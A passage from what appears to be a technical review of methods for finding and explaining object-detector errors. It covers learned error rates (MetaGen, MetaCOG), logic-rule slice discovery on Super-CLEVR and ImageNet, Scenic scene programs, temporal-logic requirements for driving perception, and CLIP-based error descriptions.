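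Suppose that a detector looks at a scene from three angles. It reports a cone every time, a cylinder twice and a sphere once. The simplest explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, that the detector missed the cylinder once, and that it invented the sphere. After many scenes, such guesses add up to a miss rate M and a false-alarm rate FA for each class. In MetaGen's model of the detector, the probability of reporting an object in any one view is

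`1 − M if the object is there, and FA if it is not`

Using these rates, MetaGen can conclude that an object is absent even when the detector reports it in most views. Suppose MetaGen has learned that a detector misses spheres 10% of the time and reports a sphere 40% of the time when there is none, and the detector now reports a sphere in three of five views. The probability of this particular pattern is 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007, if a sphere is there, and 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 0.023, if there is none. Unless spheres are common, MetaGen will conclude that there is no sphere.

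Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors, each of which processed 75 scenes. MetaGen identified the exact set of objects in 85.6% of scenes, compared with 80.3% for a simple method that accepted every object that appeared in at least half of the views, and 80.7% for a version of MetaGen that didn't learn the error rates. The advantage was greatest for unreliable detectors. At one noise level, MetaGen identified the exact set in 58.9% of scenes and the simple method in 19.2%.

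These simulated detectors made errors independently in each view, as MetaGen assumes. Real detectors often repeat a mistake, and MetaGen can detect only errors that vary between views. If a detector labels a statue as a pedestrian from every angle, MetaGen will infer that a pedestrian is there and that the detector is reliable.

*MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to three real detectors run on images of computer-generated rooms. The program now also took the camera's position as input and inferred where each object stood. After 50 short videos, its estimated error rates correlated closely with the true ones (r = 0.878).

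| Detector | Accuracy of the detector alone | With fixed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Learning the rates clearly helped with the first two detectors. With DETR, nearly all the improvement came from combining the views in three dimensions. Ngu and colleagues also used this type of detector, but the tasks are too different to predict how well the method would work on their drone images.

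Berke and colleagues describe the learned rates as easy for humans to understand, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with people. They also suggest that a sudden change in the estimates could be a sign of a distribution shift. A statement such as "this detector misses 30% of chairs" is readable and covers failures that no error rule can. But it gives only the frequency of an error, so an engineer would still have to find out whether the missed chairs were in shadow, behind a table or unusually shaped.

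## Recovering known causes of error from simulated and controlled scenes

Researchers can count how often an error rule learned from ordinary data holds, but they usually can't check whether it identifies the real cause, because the cause is unknown. One solution is to cause the errors on purpose. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera (2025) trained networks on images in which certain vehicles were very rare, then tested whether rule-learning programs could identify those vehicles from the networks' mistakes.

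A slice is a group of inputs that share describable attributes, such as images of utility bikes. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a network does badly. This method describes slices with logical rules, while others use ordinary language or only collect examples.

### Making utility bikes rare

The main experiment uses Super-CLEVR, a program that draws scenes containing 21 kinds of vehicle. Collevati and colleagues generated 10,000 training images with three to six vehicles each, and limited each of five kinds, including the utility bike, to 0.05% of all vehicles. The training set therefore has about 22 utility bikes and roughly 2,800 vehicles of each common kind. A separate validation set of 2,500 images contains all 21 kinds equally often.

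Rarity alone did not cause errors. When YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, had to classify each vehicle as an air vehicle, two-wheeler or multi-wheeler, its recall was 100% for all three classes, since a utility bike and the mountain bike it resembles are both two-wheelers. With the same images relabelled so that utility bikes were "urban bicycles" and mountain bikes were "sports bicycles", recall for urban bicycles was only 80%. If the network recognised all the tandem bikes, which make up the other half of that class, it got about 40% of the utility bikes wrong. Training for longer on the same images did not remove the problem.

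The planted cause therefore has two parts: too few examples of one vehicle, and a common lookalike with a different label.

### From images to a rule

Each validation image becomes a scene graph, a list of the objects in the image with their attributes and relations, written as logical facts. These facts describe one object in image 19:

`contains(19, 0)`  
`shape(0, utility)`  
`color(0, yellow)`  
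`direction(0, south)`  
`material(0, metal)`  
`size(0, large)`

The first fact places object 0 in image 19, and the others describe the object. The facts are correct because they come from the program that drew the image. The full vocabulary has 41 attribute values: 21 vehicle shapes, eight colours, eight directions, two materials and two sizes.

The rules come from inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples plus background facts. For each class with a recall of 95% or less, the positive examples are images in which the network got a vehicle of that class wrong, and the negative examples are images in which it got them all right. If B stands for the facts and h for the learned rules, the ideal result satisfies two requirements:

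`B ∪ h ⊨ hard(X) for every image X with an error`

`B ∪ h ⊭ hard(X) for every image X without one`

The sign ⊨ means that the facts and rules together imply the statement, and ⊭ that they don't. Perfect rules rarely exist in practice, so the programs tolerate exceptions. For urban bicycles, one of them returned this rule, shown here in the notation of the earlier examples:

`hard(X) ← contains(X, Y) ∧ utility(Y) ∧ south(Y)`

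Under this rule, an image is hard for the network if it contains a utility bike facing south. The rule includes the vehicle planted as a known cause of error, so it passes the test.

Unlike the error rules in earlier sections, this one does not mention the network's output, so it can cover vehicles that the detector missed completely. Engineers can use it to diagnose the detector's errors, but a program can't use it to catch mistakes in a new image. The program would first need the information that the object is a utility bike, which would make the detector's answer unnecessary.

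The researchers made utility bikes equally rare in every direction, so the direction in the rule doesn't match a cause of error they planted. Bikes may well be harder to tell apart from the front or back, in which case the program found a real cause of error. The experiment can't confirm this, because the kind of vehicle is the only known cause. The rule also doesn't explain why utility bikes are hard to identify. The vocabulary has no predicate for "rare in the training data" or "resembles a mountain bike", so an engineer would have to work out the reason separately.

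Another, stranger rule from the same run marks an image as hard if the image contains a utility bike facing southeast and a small metal object. Both descriptions may fit the same bike, but the rule would also cover a bike in a scene with a small metal aeroplane, and that pairing is probably a coincidence in the data.

### Three programs compared

Collevati and colleagues used three programs for learning rules. Popper looks for a short set of rules that accounts for the examples, and uses each failed attempt to exclude similar ones. FOLD-R++ reads a table with one row per image and learns general rules with exceptions. FastLAS looks for the rules with the lowest total cost, where each image with an error that the rules leave out costs 4, each correct image they cover costs 2, and each rule has a fixed cost, such as 20. Apart from a small adjustment, adding a rule is worthwhile if

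`4 × new errors covered − 2 × new correct images covered > cost of the rule`

A rule that covers 40 errors and 60 correct images passes, since 160 − 120 = 40, even though it is right only 40% of the time, but a rule that is always right and covers only four errors fails. This helps explain why FastLAS often returned no rules when the researchers raised the fixed cost or gave it fewer images.

They repeated the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, with 11 kinds of vehicle in five classes. Four kinds were rare in the training data. For example, it had 27 tandem bicycles but 500 motorhomes, both in the class "leisure vehicle". Here YOLOv5 gave each photograph a single label.

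The researchers ran the programs many times with different settings and amounts of data, then read the rules for each class and selected the attributes that appeared in at least a third of them. The final rules are therefore partly the work of people, and the cut-off affected the result. Among the rules for urban bicycles, 35.5% included north and 34.2% included south, so both directions barely met the cut-off.

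Adding up the published results for the nine problem classes in Super-CLEVR and the four in ImageNet gives these totals for the first round:

| | Popper | FOLD-R++ | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-CLEVR: runs with a rule that matched the selection | 14 of 27 | 72 of 81 | 41 of 81 |
| Super-CLEVR: rules that mention the planted vehicle | 27 of 27 | 268 of 268 | 123 of 150 |
| ImageNet: runs with a rule that matched the selection | 3 of 12 | 24 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
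| ImageNet: rules that mention the planted vehicle | 3 of 3 | 65 of 90 | 294 of 408 |

Popper was fast and its rules were short, but it found no rules for three of the nine Super-CLEVR classes and three of the four ImageNet classes. Collevati and colleagues suggest that this may be because its rules can't contain "not". FOLD-R++ was the most reliable on drawn scenes. FastLAS did best on photographs, but its 408 rules are a lot to read. On the full Super-CLEVR data, it also exceeded the one-hour limit for three classes.

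FOLD-R++ failed to recover one planted error. Jeeps were the rare kind of off-road vehicle, but all six rules it produced for that class included mountain bikes instead. The published counts don't show whether mountain bikes appear in these rules as a hard case or as an exception.

Collevati and colleagues take the agreement between programs as a reason for high confidence, writing that whenever several programs succeeded, they identified the same cause. That is partly true by definition, because a run counts as a success only if one of its rules matches the selected rule. The stronger evidence is that the selected rules identified the planted vehicle in all 13 cases.

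The paper doesn't report the rules' precision or recall on new images, but we can estimate the largest share of failures they could cover. If all eight directions are equally common, utility bikes facing north or south make up 12.5% of the urban bicycles in the validation set. The network gets 20% of urban bicycles wrong, so the two selected rules would cover at most 63% of the failures, even if it failed on every one of those utility bikes. For sports motorcycles, where the selected rule describes dirt bikes facing north, the limit is 45%.

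### Repairing the network

The researchers next used the rules to choose new training data. For Super-CLEVR they generated 500 images for each rare vehicle, with the attributes in the selected rules, and continued training. For ImageNet they added photographs of the rare vehicles until every kind had 500. This table shows the recall on Super-CLEVR, for the grouping with the most errors, and the accuracy on ImageNet:

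| Class | Rare vehicle | Before | After the first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-CLEVR: urban bicycle | Utility bike | 80% | 94% |
| Super-CLEVR: sports motorcycle | Dirt bike | 86% | 96% |
| Super-CLEVR: specialised bus | Articulated bus | 91% | 96% |
| Super-CLEVR: off-road car | Pickup truck | 92% | 98% |
| ImageNet: leisure vehicle | Tandem bicycle | 62.25% | 90.00% |
| ImageNet: motorcycle | Moped | 83.50% | 96.00% |
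| ImageNet: off-road vehicle | Jeep | 85.00% | 90.50% |
| ImageNet: passenger car | Station wagon | 80.75% | 90.25% |
| ImageNet: van | None | 88.00% | 85.75% |

After the repair, errors across all 2,200 ImageNet validation photographs fell from about 433 to 208. Longer training on the old data had not achieved the same reduction, so the new images probably caused the improvement.

This shows that the rules were useful, but not that they were complete or even necessary. On ImageNet, the new photographs reversed the imbalance that the researchers had created. An engineer would have noticed that imbalance, 27 tandem bicycles to 500 motorhomes, by counting the training images of each kind, without learning any rules. On Super-CLEVR, new utility bikes facing in all directions might have worked as well as those facing north or south. Collevati and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they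 leave the effect of rule quality on repair to future work.

A second round covered the two classes still below their targets. For urban bicycles, the rules again identified utility bikes facing north, and 500 more images raised recall from 94% to 98%.

The other class was van, whose errors nobody had planted. Minivans already had 500 training photographs, but the first repair may have made them harder to recognise by adding many photographs of jeeps and station wagons, which look similar. Popper and FOLD-R++ found no relevant rule. FastLAS produced 64 rules, 40 of which mentioned minivans, but this is weak evidence because the class contains only minivans and moving vans. After the researchers added 500 more minivan photographs, accuracy on vans was slightly lower, at 85.50%.

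They concluded that more balancing of the data probably wouldn't solve the problem. The experiment doesn't support this, because they had also reduced the initial learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, from 0.001 to 0.00000001. With steps that small, the new photographs could hardly have had any effect. The diagnosis of minivans may be right, but it was evidently harder to reach than the diagnoses of planted errors. Planted errors are simpler because each class has one main cause, which is a word in the vocabulary.

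### Describing a detector's failures in Scenic

*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019), an older study, looked at errors that nobody had planted, in scenes that the researchers controlled. They described the scenes in a programming language called Scenic. A Scenic program fixes some features of a scene and draws the rest at random. For example, it might place a car 5 to 20 metres from the camera and set the time of day anywhere between 6:00 and 18:00. The video game Grand Theft Auto V then rendered each scene as an image.

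Kim and colleagues wrote four such programs. For each one, they ran a car detector on 950 images and labelled each result correct or incorrect. They learned rules about the scene features that accompanied failure, using decision trees and anchors, a method that looks for conditions that almost guarantee a given result near one example. They then added the best rule to the Scenic program as a constraint, generated 500 new images and counted the failures again.

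| Scene | Learned conditions for failure | Failures in the original scenes | Failures with the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a traffic island | It is within 8.84 metres, in one part of the road, and of the model Pranger | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hides another | The time is after 7:30, the weather isn't "neutral", and the nearer car is within 11.3 metres | 27.7% | 44.9% |
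| Three cars merge in front of a low sun | The time is before 8:00, the weather is "neutral", one car has a certain heading, and another has little red in its colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| A car cuts in while another drifts over the centre line | Three cars are of particular models, and two have colours in narrow ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

This is a stronger test than counting errors in old data, because the researchers created new scenes that matched the rule and the detector failed more often on them. Random sampling also makes mistakes such as attributing errors to rain when a dirty lens caused them less likely. The program chose the weather independently of the car's model and colour, so none of these could appear to cause errors merely because it tended to occur with another.

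These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, however, because Kim and colleagues tried four ways of learning rules and reported the one with the highest failure rate on the new images. In the last scene, another of the four produced a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the rate without any rule.

The rules also describe very few of the failures in the test images, and in some cases their recall was zero. The rule for the last scene, for example, is very narrow because it requires three particular car models. If the program picks at random from the 14 models, those three occur together in only one scene out of 2,744, and the required colours narrow it further. The paper gives this rule a "feature space coverage" of 87%, which must measure something other than how often such scenes occur. An engineer who read the rule would learn one reliable way to make the detector fail,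 but almost nothing about the other failures in that scene.

Some of the conditions also need translation. One rule for correct detection consists only of `x coordinate ≥ −198.1`. Kim and colleagues explain that, given the camera's position, this meant the car was more than 11 metres away. The detector did better with distant cars than with close ones. This is surprising and useful to know, but a reader could not learn it from the rule without a map of the game.

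### From simulated failures to real ones

A failure found in a game may occur only because of the game's graphics. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022) avoids this problem by starting with real images on which a network failed. A search program adjusts the settings of a simulator until it produces similar images. A rule learner then describes what those settings have in common, and the simulator uses the rules to generate images for retraining the network.

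Other researchers start with a simulated failure and look for it in real data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) introduced a way to search labelled data for scenes that fit a Scenic program. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to behaviour over time.

Suppose a program describes a car that follows its lane until it gets too close to a stationary car, then changes lanes. The program picks the distance that counts as "too close" at random between 1 and 15 metres. In a recording, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 14, 10, 6 and 1.4. The car must still be following its lane at 20 metres, but the program allows either behaviour at the later moments. The recording therefore matches the program if the car follows its lane at 20 and 14 metres, changes lanes at 10 and 6, and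 follows its lane again at 1.4, but not if it is already changing lanes at 20 metres.

Kim, Shanker and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a match exactly when one exists in the labels. They also report that it was more accurate and far faster than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the accuracy test used only five videos for each of four scenarios, and both models are now old. The accuracy and speed experiments test only the search. Finding out whether a simulated failure is real also requires running the detector on the matching recordings.

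Scenic is still used in 2026, mostly to test how cars drive. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, includes a tool that writes Scenic programs from a list of manoeuvres and positions. *SPHINX* (2026) turns the description of a driving system's failure into a program for Scenic or another simulator. It rejects any scene in which the described failure doesn't occur, even if the scene is realistic. This is a useful check on the description, because a scene that caused a different failure would not confirm it.

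### What the vocabulary leaves out

A rule can include a cause of error only if it is among the listed features, and a missing feature seems to have limited the rules for the second Scenic scene, in which one car partly hides another. The game added pedestrians near the camera that were not specified in the Scenic program, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The researchers had no data from the game about these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchor method, which found the best rules in the other three scenes, did no better than decision trees here. The best rule raised the failure rate only to 44.9%, and its conditions were time, weather and distance, none of which would point an engineer to the pedestrians.

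When the vocabulary lacks a predicate for the cause of an error, another predicate can sometimes stand in for it. Kim and colleagues placed the third scene where the rising sun would cause glare. The vocabulary had no predicate for glare, but the learned rule includes the condition that the time is before 8:00. An engineer who knew the location could guess that glare was the cause, though the same rule might be wrong at another place or in another season.

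Collevati and colleagues' vocabulary has a similar gap. It describes vehicles one at a time, so no rule could express that a network fails only on bicycles next to cars. Adding relations could fix this, but an image with six vehicles has 30 ordered pairs, and each pair could have several relations. The rule learner would have more to search, when FastLAS was already running out of time, and would be more likely to find rules that fit the data by coincidence.

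The facts in a scene graph can also be wrong. Super-CLEVR's facts are correct because the same program draws each picture and writes the facts about it, but photographs have no such source of facts. For ImageNet, Collevati and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 describe each image and then corrected the descriptions by hand. They don't report how many corrections were needed or what the programs would have learned without them, so their results don't show how well the method works with fully automatic descriptions.

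*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether Popper could learn rules about simple drawn scenes from the output of an imperfect neural network. It reached an F1 of 1.0 for rules of the type "there is a large red sphere", including combinations with "and" or "or". It failed on other types, including rules about exact numbers and rules about all the objects in a scene. Most of the selected rules about rare vehicles have the "there is" form, so scattered mistakes in the descriptions might do little harm.

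Mistakes that the two networks share would be worse. Suppose the network describing the scenes also mistakes utility bikes for mountain bikes. The true labels would still show that the detector had failed, but the scene graphs would contain mountain bikes, so the learned rule would be that the detector fails on mountain bikes. An engineer who followed this rule would add more pictures of mountain bikes, which the detector already recognises, and might make its confusion worse.

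## Logical requirements checked against recorded driving

Learning error rules requires true labels, which are expensive to produce for driving because an hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames. A cheaper approach is to write logical requirements that any correct output must satisfy and have a program search recorded output for violations. Like the constraints in Logic Tensor Networks, these requirements describe intended behaviour rather than errors.

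### One requirement over four frames

Suppose that a detector labels the objects in each frame, and that a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames, gives one car the number 7. (The example is invented.)

| Frame | Time in seconds | Detection of object 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | car, confidence 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.1 | car, confidence 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.2 | none |
| 3 | 0.3 | car, confidence 0.84 |

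A real car can't cease to exist for a tenth of a second, so an engineer can suspect a mistake without seeing the video. Temporal logic, which adds signs for time to ordinary logic, can express the requirement that this output breaks:

`□ ∀c@x ( sure(c) → ¬◇( gone(c) ∧ ◇( back(c) ∧ τ − x ≤ 1 ) ) )`

The sign □ means "in every frame from here on", ◇ means "in this frame or a later one", and → means "if … then". `∀c@x` picks each object c in a frame and stores that frame's time as x, while τ is the time of the frame the program is examining. `sure(c)` is true if the detector labels c a car with confidence above 0.8. `gone(c)` is true if no object in the frame has c's number, and `back(c)` is true if one does. In words, a car the detector is sure of must not disappear and return within one second.

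The program begins with frame 0, where object 7 has a confidence of 0.91 and x is 0.0. The object is missing from frame 2 and reappears in frame 3, when τ − x is 0.3, so the requirement fails. It fails again for the car in frame 1. Frame 2 has no object 7 to check, and no frame follows frame 3.

If the tracker is right and nothing hid the car, this proves that the detector made a mistake. As with contradictory labels, it doesn't show which mistake. The detector may have missed a real car in frame 2 or reported a nonexistent car in the other three frames.

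A passing lorry can hide a car for a moment. Ruling this out as the reason a car disappeared requires spatial logic, which treats the box around each object as a set of points. For example, a car's box might run from pixel 400 to pixel 500 across the image in frame 1, while a lorry's box reaches pixel 380 in frame 1 and pixel 430 in frame 2. If the boxes are at the same height, the lorry's box in frame 2 overlaps the car's box from frame 1, and the requirement can allow the disappearance. Without such an overlap, the disappearance still counts as a violation.

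### What the two logics can express

Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018. Its formulas can refer to an object's number, class, confidence and coordinates at different times, which is enough to describe the flickering car. Evaluating a formula can also give a number instead of just true or false. For example, if the confidence must be above 0.6 and the detector's confidence is 0.75, the result can be a margin of 0.15.

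*Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, an Arizona State University patent on the logic, shows how much the result of a check depends on the wording of the requirement. In its example, a cyclist must remain a cyclist for the next five frames with a confidence above 0.6, or a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 must appear within 40 pixels. The example recording passes with this alternative. That may be good enough for a car that only needs to brake for a person, but confusion about an object's class can be dangerous. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and so couldn't predict her path.

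In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite this crash as a reason for their more powerful Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL combines TQTL with spatial logic, so it can express that boxes overlap, that an object doesn't jump across the image, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one point from the laser scanner. Unlike TQTL, it returns only true or false.

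Unlike the flicker formula, one of their requirements covers a car that disappears for good. If the detector reports an object with high confidence away from the edges of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, another object must be hiding it. They used this requirement to check which cars people had marked "largely occluded" in KITTI, a well-known collection of recorded drives. They found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. The check took less than two seconds for one recording of 390 images. However, a car hidden behind a tree would still violate the requirement if nobody had labelled the tree.

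Requirements over time can also reveal objects that a system missed, which error rules can't do. In two laser scans from another collection, nuScenes, a car appears in the second scan but not in the first. This breaks the requirement that a car driving towards the vehicle must already have existed one frame earlier.

All these checks depend on the object numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also print the output of a detector for six KITTI frames. Judging by the boxes, the detector finds a cyclist in frame 3, misses it in frame 4 and finds it again in frame 5. But in frame 4 the cyclist's number belongs to a narrower box labelled "pedestrian", so the number never disappears. A check for flickering would find nothing, although a check for stable classes would report a change from cyclist to pedestrian. One can compare overlapping boxes instead of numbers, but this makes the formulas more complicated.

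### What checking costs

No known algorithm can check every STPL formula quickly, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues concentrate on formulas that don't use a stored object or moment inside the scope of another stored moment. The flicker formula qualifies because it stores only x.

Even then, the work grows with the square of the number of frames and, more steeply, with the number of object variables. The requirement about hidden objects compares up to three objects at a time, so a frame with 20 objects has 20³ = 8,000 combinations. Checking 25 frames took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per frame, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20, and 20 seconds with 40. A recording of 200 frames with up to 24 objects took 47 seconds on a laptop processor, which is acceptable for checking recordings but too slow for use in a moving car.

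Simpler requirements are fast enough to check while driving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that looks back only as far as a formula requires. One requirement is that any object detected away from the edges of the frame with a confidence above 0.8 must also have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. With ten objects, the check took about half a millisecond per frame. But this version of the requirement makes no exception for a car that emerges from behind a lorry. The researchers ran the program only in a driving simulator and measured its speed, not how many of the detector's errors it found.

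### 243 requirements for road scenes

The largest test of written requirements ignores time. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 requirements for ROAD, a collection of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. People had drawn boxes around the objects in these videos and given each box some of 41 labels for agents, actions and locations. A typical requirement is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once:

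`¬red(X) ∨ ¬green(X)`

Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together, much like the contradiction between toyota and us. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives two more examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Two requirements make labels mandatory: every box must have an agent label, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location label. The rest resemble "whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together, the 243 requirements reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to 5 million.

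Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote an initial set of requirements by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that every human label in the dataset satisfied. Selecting the requirements therefore took labelled data, although applying them to new video doesn't. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also left out the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the vehicle at once, because some of the human labels broke it by mistake. Leaving it out keeps the labels consistent with the requirements, but a model can then make the same contradiction without violating any requirement.

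They then tested six video models. Each model returns a label if the label's score exceeds a threshold. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one requirement at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and 99% did at 0.9.

These figures may overstate the problem. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, the ones that require an agent and a location. Most predictions broke roughly two, and the share was highest at the strictest threshold, where models return the fewest labels. Many violations therefore probably came from boxes with too few labels, which a driving system might ignore anyway. All six models did label some traffic lights both red and green, but the paper doesn't count such contradictions separately. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for current ones.

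### Enforcing the requirements

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two ways to make the models comply with the requirements. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, as in Logic Tensor Networks, and they tested three versions of its arithmetic. The second leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver to change its labels until they satisfy all 243 requirements. The solver either changes as few labels as possible or gives priority to labels on which the model is usually unreliable and currently has low confidence. The scores below combine precision and recall over all labels on a scale from 0 to 100. A box counts as found if it matches the true box reasonably well. For the penalty, the table shows the best score among the three versions.

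| Model | Original | Penalty in training | Output: fewest changes | Output: weighted changes | Penalty and weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.97 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 28.16 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.91 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.98 |

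The penalty raised the best scores by up to 1.4 points but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions with violations. The gains also depended on the version used, since 6 of the 18 combinations of model and penalty scored below the original model.

The models violated requirements in over 90% of their predictions. Changing the output removed every violation, usually in about a millisecond, but hardly changed the scores. Making as few changes as possible left all six models slightly worse, perhaps partly because the smallest repair is often arbitrary. For example, adding "traffic light" may be enough to repair a box with no labels, because traffic lights need no location. Weighted changes avoided this loss but raised scores by at most 0.18 points. Since removing every violation left accuracy almost the same, consistency is evidently a poor measure of how often a model is right.

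### Mistakes that break no requirement

A detector that labels a parked trailer "car" in every frame satisfies the flicker requirement, and so does one that misses the trailer in every frame or one that returns no detections at all. This matters when engineers use requirements to compare models. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to compare two popular detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and proposed it as a measure that works without true labels. Such a comparison can show which detector is steadier, but the steadier detector may be missing more objects.

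A requirement can also hold because it never applied. In the six KITTI frames, no pedestrian has a confidence above 0.8, so a requirement that covers only pedestrians above that threshold holds without testing anything. The threshold would also exclude the cyclist that disappears, which has a confidence of 0.59 in the frame before. Engineers should count how often a requirement applied, not only how often it failed.

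Some violations hardly matter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car only after nine missed detections in a row, and calculates that five more would lead to a crash. A single missed frame is harmless for this system, so a requirement that allowed up to eight consecutive misses would be more useful than one that allowed none. The right requirement also depends on the frame rate. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used a check for flickering objects on ordinary video but not on nuScenes, which has only two frames per second, so a car can really leave the view between one frame and the next.

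The temporal-logic studies don't report what share of a detector's errors their requirements catch, so they can't be compared with monitors that use no logic. Those monitors are also unreliable. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the activity inside a three-dimensional object detector over several frames. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of about 50% when catching 80% of the failures. A written requirement that caught fewer failures might still be useful if its alarms were nearly always right, and an engineer could at least see what each alarm was about.

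The predicates are another weak point, because a network has to supply them. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that this often requires additional networks, which are resource-intensive and brittle. They instead apply temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network represents what it senses. In robot manipulation tasks, the results closely matched the ground truth. A reader can follow the order of events in such a formula, but a condition on an embedding is harder to interpret than a predicate such as "car".

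### Requirements from data and language models

People have to think of a requirement before they can write it, and even the experts who designed STPL find its formulas complicated. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that language models could translate English into STPL, but warn against assuming that the translation is always correct. If a language model left `τ − x ≤ 1` out of the flicker formula, the formula would still be valid, but it would also forbid a car from driving away and returning a minute later. An engineer who can't read the formula wouldn't notice the mistake until it caused false alarms.

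Mining requirements from data would also save people from thinking of them. A poster from the research project behind STPL, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, lists the lack of a systematic way to do this as an open problem. In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose mining requirements from training data and using language models to add crashes and unusual cases that the data lack. They name noisy and hallucinated data as a main challenge, but systematic mistakes may be a greater one. If the training labels always omit cyclists behind parked cars, a mining program could infer that cyclists are never there.

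*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for learning such checks. Its system learns from existing labels and models what is normal, then ranks unusual labels as possible errors. On real data, the ranking was up to twice as precise as earlier hand-written checks and other standard methods. However, the system doesn't produce logic, so the engineer gets a list of suspicious labels rather than a general statement to inspect.

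Much of the work from 2026 concerns how a car drives rather than what it perceives. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft temporal logic for creating test scenarios. *STADA* (2026) generates tests from requirements such as stopping, waiting and proceeding at a stop sign, and *MakSafe* (2026) checks whether vehicles follow road safety rules.

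The closest of these projects to real use is *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), which derives requirements from traffic law. Its monitor travelled in the boots of 20 automated vehicles during a national competition in China and checked their movements in 15 scenarios. The most common failures were right-of-way errors and illegal crossings of road markings. The vehicles drove on real roads, but the other traffic was virtual, and the monitor received all road users' positions directly. It therefore tested the vehicles' driving but not whether their cameras recognised anything correctly.

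None of these works documents the use of a mined or machine-written requirement to monitor perception in a vehicle in service. Zheng and colleagues list industrial deployment as the last of six future steps. Carmakers may use such checks internally without publishing them.

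## Error categories and plain-language descriptions

Engineers often describe a network's errors in a plain sentence, such as "the classifier has trouble with bicycles in snow", or sort them into categories such as "miscounted" and "misread text". Both kinds of description are easier to write than a logical rule, and software can now produce both automatically. The case for formal logic therefore depends on what it can do that sentences and categories can't.

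### Finding a phrase for a group of errors

The rule learners that Collevati and colleagues tested could use only attributes that someone had listed. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead selects from a large collection of ordinary phrases. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns any image or phrase into a list of numbers, and the numbers for a photograph are close to those for a phrase that fits it.

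Suppose that a classifier mistakes some bicycles for motorcycles, and that the true labels are available. Domino then works in three steps:

1. CLIP converts each photograph into a list of numbers, z.
2. A clustering program forms groups of photographs that have similar numbers, the same true label y and the same answer ŷ from the classifier. It measures how well a photograph fits a group by `P(z | group) × P(y | group)^γ × P(ŷ | group)^γ`. If γ (gamma) is 0, only appearance counts. A higher γ separates the bicycles that the classifier got wrong from those it got right.
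3. For a group with many errors, the program subtracts the average numbers of all bicycles from the average numbers of the group, and looks for the phrase that best matches the difference.

The subtraction matters because the best phrase for a group of bicycles would otherwise usually be "a bicycle". Imagine that CLIP returned only two numbers, one for how much an image looks like a bicycle and one for snow. (Real lists have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.)

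| | Bicycle | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the group | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of all bicycles | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 0.4 |
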